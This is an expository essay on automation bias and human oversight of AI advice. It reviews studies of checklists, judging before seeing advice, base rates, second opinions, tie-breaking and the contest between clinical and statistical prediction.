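The most famous evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. The surgical team paused to go through items aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, asked about allergies and antibiotics, and counted the sponges and needles.

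Deaths fell by almost half. Ontario later encouraged its hospitals to adopt surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals.

| | Operations before / after | Deaths before / after | Complications before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% / 0.8% | 11.0% / 7.0% |
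| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% / 0.65% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the sample was large enough to estimate the effect on deaths fairly precisely. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The figures from the eight hospitals imply a ratio of about 0.53, far below that interval. So the Ontario checklists may have prevented some deaths, but their effect was much smaller than the original result.

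Defenders of checklists prefer the explanation that many Ontario teams did not really use them. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a leading figure in patient safety, argued this in an editorial published alongside the study. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a hospital can report a completed form even if nobody paused or spoke. The eight hospitals in the first study had training, local leaders and researchers watching. Three months may also be too short for a team to change its habits, and Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

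The other possibility is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, so its results could also reflect other improvements at those hospitals during the study, or the extra care people take when they know someone is watching. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design, introducing the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell overall from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. These results make it hard to dismiss the benefit altogether, and they fit the view that much depends on how a hospital introduces the checklist.

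All of this evidence bears only indirectly on the illusion of validity. Most of the checklist's 19 items catch steps the team forgot, such as giving an antibiotic, which anyone in the room can verify. A surgeon who is confident in a wrong diagnosis could still complete every item.

### Checklists against diagnostic error

Trials on diagnosis come closer to the problem, but their results are weaker. Ely and Graber (2015), in *Checklists to Prevent Diagnostic Errors*, randomly assigned 14 primary care physicians to work as usual or to read a list of possible diagnoses aloud with the patient after the examination. The physicians with lists clearly considered more diagnoses, an average of 6.5 per patient against 3.4. Their error rate was also lower, at 11.2% against 17.8%. But the trial had only 100 patients and 17 errors in all, so chance could easily produce such a difference, and it remains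 open whether the list made diagnoses more accurate.

In *Differential Diagnosis Checklists Reduce Diagnostic Error Differentially* (2021), Kämmer and colleagues gave 90 advanced medical students six simulated cases, some with a list of 17 diagnoses that could explain the patient's main complaint. To test the effect of a faulty list, the researchers left the correct diagnosis off in half of the cases that had one.

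| | Correct diagnoses | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 2 min 59 s |
| List that includes the correct diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s |
| List that omits it | 43% | 4 min 20 s |

The drop from 49% to 43% could be chance, but the incomplete list clearly did not protect the students from error, and they spent about 45% longer on each case. The lists also did not change how many tests they ordered. Such a list seems to work more by supplying the answer than by making people investigate. The value of an AI-generated list therefore depends, like that of any other AI advice, on whether it contains the right answer.

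Checklists about thinking in general have done worse. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A Cognitive Forcing Tool to Mitigate Cognitive Bias*, tested SLOW, a four-part reminder that prompted people to ask whether they were sure and why, what information was lacking, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case was. The 76 participants made about as many errors with it as without it. Some said it had made them more thoughtful, which is slightly alarming because a procedure that makes people feel more careful without making them more accurate could strengthen the illusion.

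*Dual-Process Cognitive Interventions to Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lambe et al., 2016), a systematic review of 28 studies, found the most consistent benefit from *guided reflection*. In a typical version, the doctor writes down the findings that support her diagnosis, those that count against it, and those she would expect but has not found. She then repeats this for other diagnoses. This is slower than a checklist and more like the army interview, because she has to produce specific evidence before returning to her diagnosis. Most of these experiments used written cases, which already contain all the facts, whereas a doctor on a ward first has to think of looking for them.

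Few trials, even in 2025 and 2026, have tested written checklists on people who are also receiving AI advice. The surgical and diagnostic results can't substitute for such trials, because none of those studies included a machine that recommended the wrong answer. Cockpit research includes such a case, but it is more than thirty years old.

### The engine-fire simulation

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave airline crews in a flight simulator an engine problem shortly after takeoff. Some crews had a traditional paper checklist and others had electronic versions. Mosier later described the dilemma from the pilot's point of view in *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids*. The aircraft has probably sucked birds into one or both engines. The usual signs, such as engine readings and vibration, show the left engine recovering and the right one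 getting worse. But following the electronic aids' instructions would mean shutting down the "fire damaged" left engine and relying on one that barely works.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the traditional one. They describe the wrong engine as the one that was not on fire. In Mosier's account, both engines may have been damaged, and the danger was in shutting down the better one. In both accounts, the instrument readings contradicted the instruction.

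The difference between the checklists probably lay in who did the checking. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two electronic designs tested at NASA, apparently in the same simulation. The "manual-sensed" design required the crew to acknowledge each item, while the "automatic-sensed" design marked items as complete by itself. A pilot using paper has to look at the engine display to answer an item about the engine, but with the automatic design he can read on the checklist that the item is satisfied.

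Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when they rely on the system state shown in the checklist instead of looking at the system, and thought this could lead to dangerous errors. In terms of the illusion of validity, the pilot sees a fire warning, an instruction that follows from it, and a row of completed items, all consistent with each other. But if all three depend on the same sensors, this is the two-cue problem again, with the checklist as the second cue.

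The famous percentages deserve caution because Degani and Palmer had only twelve crews. If this was the same simulation and the crews were split equally among the three checklists, then 75% means three crews out of four and 25% means one out of four. Even if the checklists made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in one direction or the other about half the time (34 of 70 possible arrangements). The experiment is a good demonstration of how a checklist can pass a machine's error on to the pilot, but poor evidence of how often that happens.

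Working from memory instead of a checklist does not solve the problem. Mosier and colleagues compared crews who used the checklist with crews who performed the steps from memory, and concluded that relying on memory also discourages people from gathering information. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a small study of 16 pilots, found errors when pilots did emergency steps from memory, and warned that acting before analyzing the situation can make the original fault harder to identify.

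Automation also solves problems, and Boorman (2001), writing from Boeing, lists errors that an electronic checklist can prevent. When a fault message appears, the software puts the matching checklist in a queue. It shows which checklists are unfinished, moves the crew to the correct branch of a procedure, and defers steps that belong later in the flight to the approach or landing checklist. Paper checklists do none of this, so crews using them had to pick the checklist themselves. Burian, a NASA researcher, notes that crews sometimes misread the signs of a problem and run the wrong one.

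Automatic checklist selection removes that mistake as long as the fault message is right. If the message is wrong, the crew gets the wrong checklist. More recent work has not settled how large this danger is. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) tried an even more automated design with 12 pilots but did not examine automation bias.

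It would be sensible to have the software track which checklist items are unfinished, which it does well, and leave the readings to the crew. The software should not supply the answer to an item about whether its own warning is correct.

### A checklist for a deterioration alert

A hospital could apply the same division to an alert that a patient is getting dangerously ill. Suppose a 70-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery, and the software displays a high risk of deterioration, with a pulse of 124, an oxygen level of 86% and "possible chest infection" as the explanation. The nurse has a five-item checklist. Nobody has tested this list, but each item is based on a failure that researchers have described.

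| Item | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the alert to the patient's wristband and note the time of the readings. | Another patient's data, or old data | Current readings that are wrong |
| 2. Count the pulse and breathing by hand, and move the oxygen probe to another finger. | A loose or faulty sensor | A correct reading with a harmless cause, such as a fast pulse from pain |
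| 3. Score breathing, circulation and alertness separately from 0 to 3. | One alarming number that colors everything else | A problem in something the list leaves out, such as the kidneys |
| 4. Write down a finding that does not fit the explanation, or where you looked for one. | A search that stopped too early | A wrong explanation that fits everything the nurse can see |
| 5. Only now decide what to do, and write down when to check again. | A wrong decision that she can still reverse | Harm that happens before the next check |

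If the oxygen probe was loose, item 2 will show it in a minute or two. The new oxygen reading is 97% and the pulse taken by hand is 80, so the measurements no longer support the alert.

Now suppose the readings are correct but the man has a blood clot in his lung, which can produce the same fast pulse and low oxygen as a chest infection. Items 1 to 3 correctly confirm that he is seriously ill, and the nurse calls a doctor. But they also seem to support the software's explanation, although they are not evidence for an infection over a clot. Only item 4 might help her tell the two apart, if she notices that he has no fever and one swollen calf. If she finds no such signs, she will finish the list more convinced of the infection than when she began. A step that made her name a rival explanation would help more here, but she would then be comparing explanations as well as confirming items.

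The checklist also doesn't help a patient whose deterioration the software misses, because nurses complete it only after an alert. Skitka's training failed to reduce this kind of error. To help these patients, the hospital would have to require nurses to complete items 2 and 3 on regular rounds, for patients with and without alerts.

### Box-ticking

People who complete the same list hundreds of times stop thinking about it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), with practice a pilot's sense of having finished one item prompts the next, and the pilot can move through the checklist with little thought. The sequence also needs a cue to start it, such as a captain's command or the sight of the runway. An interruption can remove that cue or leave the pilot thinking he has done an item he never reached.

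Misusing a checklist can be fatal. In *Cockpit Checklists*, a field study of how airline crews use them, Degani and Wiener describe three major accidents within 25 months in which investigators gave checklist misuse as a probable cause. The crews were experienced, and they worked in the profession that other fields treat as the model for using checklists.

One reply is to require a number instead of a tick. A busy nurse can tick "Pulse checked" from the doorway, but to fill in "Pulse by hand: ___" she has to count, make up a number or copy the monitor's. Supervisors can compare the handwritten numbers with the monitor's, which they can't do with ticks. If the numbers always match exactly, the nurses are probably copying. Ticking items without doing them may also explain part of the gap between the high compliance that Ontario's hospitals reported and the small effect.

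Shorter lists help too, since people who keep checking items without ever finding a problem learn to ignore the rest of the list. But many items are there to catch rare failures, so checking them will seldom reveal a problem. A hospital can get around this by planting occasional test cases for staff to find, as long as these don't put patients at risk.

### How reassuring is a completed checklist?

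A user who has completed every item will naturally feel surer, and she should, if wrong recommendations often fail the checklist. Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases and 95% of its right recommendations pass. If 80% of its wrong ones also pass, the chance that a recommendation is right after passing is

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.914

The nurse has completed the whole checklist, but the chance that the recommendation is right has risen by less than two percentage points. If only 20% of wrong recommendations pass, that chance rises to 97.7%, and the chance of error falls by more than three-quarters, from 10% to 2.3%. When the software answers the items from the same data that produced its recommendation, right and wrong recommendations may pass equally often, in which case the chance that the recommendation is right stays at 90%.

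The hospital needs to know how often a wrong recommendation passes the checklist, which completion rates do not measure. It can find out by having nurses who do not know the outcomes apply the checklist to old cases in which the software was wrong. It can then remove items that never stop a wrong recommendation, unless they guard against something rare and very serious.

Dropping them also saves time, and lost time is the most practical objection to checklists. If a ward gets 30 alerts a day and the list takes four minutes, it uses two hours of nursing time daily, and other patients wait while the nurse writes. Suppose one alert in 50 would otherwise lead to a harmful mistake and the list catches half of these. It then takes 400 minutes, over 100 alerts, to prevent one mistake. That is little time for preventing needless surgery but a lot for preventing an extra blood test. A hospital could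 keep the full list for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse and use only the wristband and the hand-counted pulse for the others.

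## What should a recommendation be compared with, and does comparing help?

A nurse can confirm every item on a checklist without asking what else might explain the patient's condition. A *comparison protocol* requires her, before she acts, to compare the recommendation with something else, such as her own earlier judgment, a base rate, a rival answer, a second opinion or the system's record. The comparison can expose a wrong recommendation only if the other source points to a different answer, so its usefulness depends heavily on how independent the two are.

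### The user's own judgment, written down first

In a judgment-first protocol, a nurse examines the patient and records her own estimate, say a 30% chance of infection, before seeing the software's alert. She then reads the alert and keeps or changes her estimate. This order should limit *anchoring*, the influence of an early number or answer on later judgment. If she reads the alert first, she will tend to look for signs that match it, and afterwards she can't tell what she would have thought without it.

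In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements how likely a defendant was to be guilty. About half saw an AI system's assessment before judging, and the others saw it afterwards. The researchers scripted the assessment to be right in the first two cases and to contradict the witnesses in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had.

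The people who had judged first then saw the machine's wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. Only 43% of them now gave the right verdict, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 gave the right verdict, 10 gave the machine's, and the other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. The wrong advice seems to have made people doubt a correct answer more often than it led them to adopt the machine's.

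A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had similar results. People made better first judgments when they made them before seeing wrong advice. But once the advice appeared, 31% of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

Professionals may have the opposite problem. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI system's flags along with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The final diagnoses matched the system on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap looks small partly because 93% of the findings were absent, so both groups agreed with the system most of the time.

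The flags' influence is easier to see at the cutoff. The system flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. At that point, radiologists who saw the flags from the start became an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to report the finding, compared with 11 points for those who judged the case before seeing them. The difference came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care.

But the radiologists who judged first hardly used the advice. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the system's. For findings on which experts seldom disagree, the two groups' accuracy was as follows:

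| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flags shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Flags shown after a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

Judging first gained four points when the system was wrong and lost two when it was right. On these figures, judging first helps overall only if the system is wrong more than a third of the time, but with so few radiologists neither difference is reliable. Writing an answer down may anchor the user to it, because she has already formed a coherent account of the case before she sees the advice.

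Earlier studies also disagree. According to Agudo and colleagues, predictions about criminal defendants in Green and Chen (2019) were most accurate when people made one judgment before seeing an algorithm's assessment and another afterward. Fogliato and colleagues call that gain marginal, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference.

Judging first preserves an opinion that the machine has not influenced, but this loses much of its benefit if the system discards that opinion when the user clicks "confirm". Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should review any conflict between them.

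### The base rate

Before acting on an alert, the user can also look up how common the condition is among patients like this one. This targets the error in the Tom W. experiment, where people judged Tom's likely field of study by how well a sketch of him matched the stereotype and neglected the size of the field.

Suppose some software alerts for 90% of patients who have sepsis (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its *specificity*), on a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

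| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts are true, or about 16%. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 49 to 1. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors asked about such tests often answer with the sensitivity, here 90%.

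An alert that is usually false can still be useful. This one raises a patient's estimated risk from 2% to 16%, which justifies examining the patient if a missed case is much worse than a wasted visit, but doesn't justify ending the search for other explanations.

Doing the same calculation in odds shows how the probability changes when the nurse adds something she has seen herself. The odds of sepsis before the alert are 2 to 98. An alert is nine times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, giving 18 to 98. Suppose she then finds a fever, and fever is four times as common in patients with sepsis. The odds become 72 to 98, a probability of 42%. That last step is valid only if the fever is new information. If the software had already used the patient's temperature, she is counting it twice, and the true probability may still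 be close to 16%.

The base rate built into the software may also be wrong. If developers train a system on equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, the starting odds are 1 to 1, the same evidence raises them to 9 to 1, and the screen displays 90%. On the ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, that patient's probability of sepsis is 16%. The software could be perfectly calibrated on its training data and still give a figure 74 percentage points too high on this ward.

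In an online experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from a model trained either on balanced data or on too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for people to tell when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The sample was small and the patients were not real, but users do not seem well placed to notice when software predicts a rare disease too often.

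Asking users to do the calculation themselves is unlikely to work. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved Bayesian problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as counts, as in the table above. Many of those who fail with counts convert them back into probabilities and then make mistakes. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with medical and psychology students in which 36% of answers were right with counts and 22% with odds, the method used in the fever example.

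A hospital would do better to work out the figure in advance and print it beside the alert: "On this ward, about 16 of every 100 alerts are true." Each ward needs its own figure, because in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, 69% of the same software's alerts would be true.

### Rival answers

The nurse whose patient had a blood clot that looked like a chest infection needed to name another explanation and look for a finding, such as the swollen calf, that she could use to distinguish the two. A base rate would not have helped her.

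In the classic experiment, from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), people answered two-choice questions and stated how confident they were. When they first had to list reasons for and against each answer, their confidence matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against the choice helped, presumably because people had already thought of the supporting reasons.

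This bears directly on the illusion of validity because the extra step changed people's confidence by interrupting one-sided reasoning. It also supports the fourth item on the nurse's checklist, which is to look for a finding that does not fit. But the questions tested general knowledge, and people came up with the first answers themselves. Arguing against a machine's answer may be easier, because people have no pride invested in it, or harder, if the machine has already given a fluent case for it.

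Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate version. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, disregards items consistent with all of them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

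Analysis of competing hypotheses has performed poorly in tests, although it seems well suited to countering the appeal of an overly coherent story. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts just trained in the method with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. In an earlier test by Lehner and colleagues (2008), the method reduced bias toward a first hypothesis only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

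One likely reason is that marking an item "consistent" or "inconsistent" doesn't record how strongly it favors one explanation, and the table has no place for base rates. Mandel and colleagues had more success adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

Another approach is to change what the machine displays. Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that systems stop leading with a recommendation and instead give the evidence for and against each option the user is considering. Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system and found that people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations. They relied less on the machine when it was wrong, but also slightly less when it was right. The user still has to think of the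 options, and if the same model supplies all the evidence, a flaw in the model can bias the evidence on both sides.

Showing only a runner-up alongside the recommendation helps less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on the 76 it had answered wrongly. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of overreliance. Overreliance may not explain all of it, because the right answer was always one of the two shown when the model's first choice was right, but may often have been missing when that choice was wrong.

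### A second person or system

A second opinion is a common safeguard for a big decision. Agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence if they make mistakes in the same cases.

Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If *e* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

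If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so they agree in 82%. Of those agreements, 1 in 82, or 1.2%, is wrong. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 98% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

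When two systems make more similar errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, as with the correlated aptitude tests. A user who often sees them agree may take this as a sign of quality, when it shows only that they are nearly the same system.

Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

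People's judgments also become more alike when they use the same software. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they used the AI system. Some of that increase may have come from radiologists becoming more accurate, but agreement would also rise if they made the same mistakes. A colleague's second opinion is therefore a weaker check if the colleague has already seen the software's answer.

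How well a second reader catches errors also varies with the kind of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader corrected 63% of the AI system's false alarms about harmless large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A hospital that measured only the first kind would greatly overestimate how well its second readers catch errors.

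*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers reconstructed this arrangement from existing data on 10 tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The arrangement was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all 10 tasks, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

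The gain came from an unexpected place. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the two arrangements compared like this:

| | AI right: its answer prevailed | AI wrong: the person's answer prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides separately | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tie-breakers accepted far more of the AI's correct answers but caught fewer of its errors, because people judging separately still tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. Tie-breaking did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, tie-breaking does better overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these data it was right 77% of the time.

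This arrangement has mixed results as a remedy for the illusion of validity. It prevents a confident display from influencing anyone's judgment, but the person and the machine can still reach the same wrong answer, and then no one checks it again. The comparison with ordinary advice also slightly favors the arrangement, because the arrangement uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and ordinary advice uses none.

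### The system's record on similar cases

For the last comparison, the user checks how often the system has been right in similar cases, and relies on that record instead of the impression the display gives.

In the lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people who did not know how accurate their AI adviser was could not tell from the advice alone, and they switched to its answer about equally often whether its quality was low, medium or high. When they learned its accuracy, they relied less on the low-quality and medium-quality advisers and just as much on the high-quality one. Of all the comparisons, telling people the adviser's accuracy most clearly reduced misplaced reliance without reducing justified reliance.

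A warning without numbers can help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts doing a simulated medical task adopted less of an AI system's bias after being warned that the system could err. But a general warning applies equally to every recommendation, so users can't use it to pick out the bad ones.

Many workplaces don't show staff the track record of the software they use. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend, a figure the screen does not display. These numbers are weaker evidence of misplaced trust than they may seem, because the 3.2% covers all ratings, and a prison might sensibly take precautions with someone who has an 18% chance of reoffending. But an official who takes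 "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" is badly mistaken, and a line on the screen giving the 18% figure could correct the mistake.

The hard part of the comparison is deciding which past cases count as similar. Suppose a system has been right in 94% of 3,000 cases, and the current patient is over 80 with failing kidneys. The hospital has 12 such patients on file, and the system was right about 9 of them, or 75%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. The 94% figure is more precise, but it may not apply to this patient. A good display would show both figures with their case counts, so that the user doesn't just take whichever supports what she already thinks.

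### No arrangement won everywhere

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) reports four medical studies that tested several of these comparisons against each other. Fourteen radiologists read knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs, which trace the heart's electrical activity), 16 orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judged endoscopy videos. The figures are the share of correct diagnoses.

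| | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Judgment first, then advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Separate judgments, second person breaks ties | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

In both studies that tested the two orders, people were more accurate when they saw the advice with the case than when they judged the case first, by 7 points for MRI scans and 16 for ECGs. In three of the four studies, people who judged first were less accurate than the AI alone. The radiologists who judged MRI scans before seeing the advice were one point more accurate than they were without help, so they must have gained very little from a system that was better than they were. This is consistent with Fogliato and colleagues' finding that veterinary radiologists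 rarely revised a diagnosis once they had made it.

Nobody actually ran the tie-breaking arrangement in these studies. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing participants' first judgments at random, whereas Berger and colleagues had worked through every possible pair of people. A short formula explains why it came first in three studies and did so badly with ECGs. Let people be right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, all independently. The final answer is what a majority of two people and the AI would choose, so it is right if both people are right, or if one person and the AI are:

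*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

For MRI, with *h* = 0.76 and *a* = 0.80, this gives 87%, as in the table. For ECGs, with 0.54 and 0.70, it gives 64%. Two people can outvote the AI only when they agree, so the arrangement beats the AI alone only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI is. Two people who agree are right 91% of the time if each is 76% accurate, but only 58% of the time if each is 54% accurate, so adding their votes to those of a 70% accurate AI lowers accuracy.

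The same condition limits the method as software improves. Once a system is right more than 91% of the time, tie-breakers who are right 76% of the time will make the results worse. Shared errors lower that threshold. For endoscopy, the formula predicts 88% and the simulation gave 85%, as one would expect if doctors and software get some of the same videos wrong.

The arrangements also differ in how many human judgments they require. For 100 MRI scans, showing the advice with the case takes 100 judgments and judging first takes 200, although the reader already knows the scan the second time. Tie-breaking takes about 132, because the first reader and the AI disagreed on 32% of the scans. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no single arrangement suits every setting and recommend running a small pilot before choosing, to measure people's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and people's ability to tell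 good advice from bad. Two of the studies had only 14 and 16 doctors, so the exact percentages are less dependable than that advice.

### Friction and its price

Judging first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) brought the idea into research on AI advice. In its experiment, participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and chose a replacement. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait while it loaded. These steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but every group still relied on it sometimes.

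Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also mainly benefited people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, so the employees who most need the step may gain the least from it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can impair performance.

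Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on their judgments, especially among people low in need for cognition. The paper also cites five experiments, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If the same holds for steps that slow people down, a pause alone does little, and designers should focus on making contrary evidence quick to find.

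Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation does not always slow them down. Fogliato and colleagues expected it to slow radiologists, but those who judged first and those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately both averaged just over three minutes an image. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The step more clearly reduced acceptance, since radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. If a hospital requires it, staff may stop consulting the software.

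A system can also create friction by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong, a method called *selective prediction*. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians whose accuracy had fallen with AI advice.

| | 78 clinicians who had used such tools | 181 who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost with AI advice | 9 points | 12 points |
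| Accuracy recovered when the system withheld some advice | 9 points | 3 points |
| Rise in missed cases compared with no AI | 2 points | 13 points |

When the system showed no advice, the newcomers may have assumed that nothing was wrong. If so, some users treat a blank screen as a recommendation, and the software should display "no advice: examine the patient yourself" instead.

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proposes a system that never recommends anything. It waits for the doctor's plan and then questions it, for example by pointing to a test result that fits the plan badly. This automates the useful half of Koriat's experiment, in which people considered a reason against their answer. The paper describes a possible prototype for chronic low back pain but reports no trial, so we don't know whether doctors would answer the questions or learn to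 click past them. The system would also have to be selective. If it objected to every plan, its objections wouldn't help doctors tell which plans are bad, and a doctor who got a question after each of 40 patients would soon treat it as another box to tick.

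## When should the rules let a person overrule the machine?

The checklists and comparisons described so far leave the final decision to a person, who can *override* the system by departing from its recommendation. Many psychologists who studied errors in human judgment wanted to replace the person with a formula. If they were right, a protocol that encourages a doctor to overrule an accurate system may reintroduce the errors it was meant to prevent.

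### Experts against formulas

In *clinical prediction*, a person considers the information and forms a judgment. *Statistical prediction* combines the information by a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, so the same information always gives the same answer. Either method can use subjective information. For example, a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 comparison in which psychiatrists and a 30-item scale each predicted how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of the scale's items were vague, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character, and its designer had chosen the weights by judgment. Across all the patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time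 and the psychiatrists about 45%.

Meehl's 1954 review prompted many more comparisons of experts with formulas. Grove and Meehl report an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health or human behavior. They counted a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

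In most of these studies, the experts had all of the formula's information and some of their own. No study gave the formula more information than the experts. Experience and professional training made little or no difference to how well the experts did against the formula. The eight studies in which the experts did better had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

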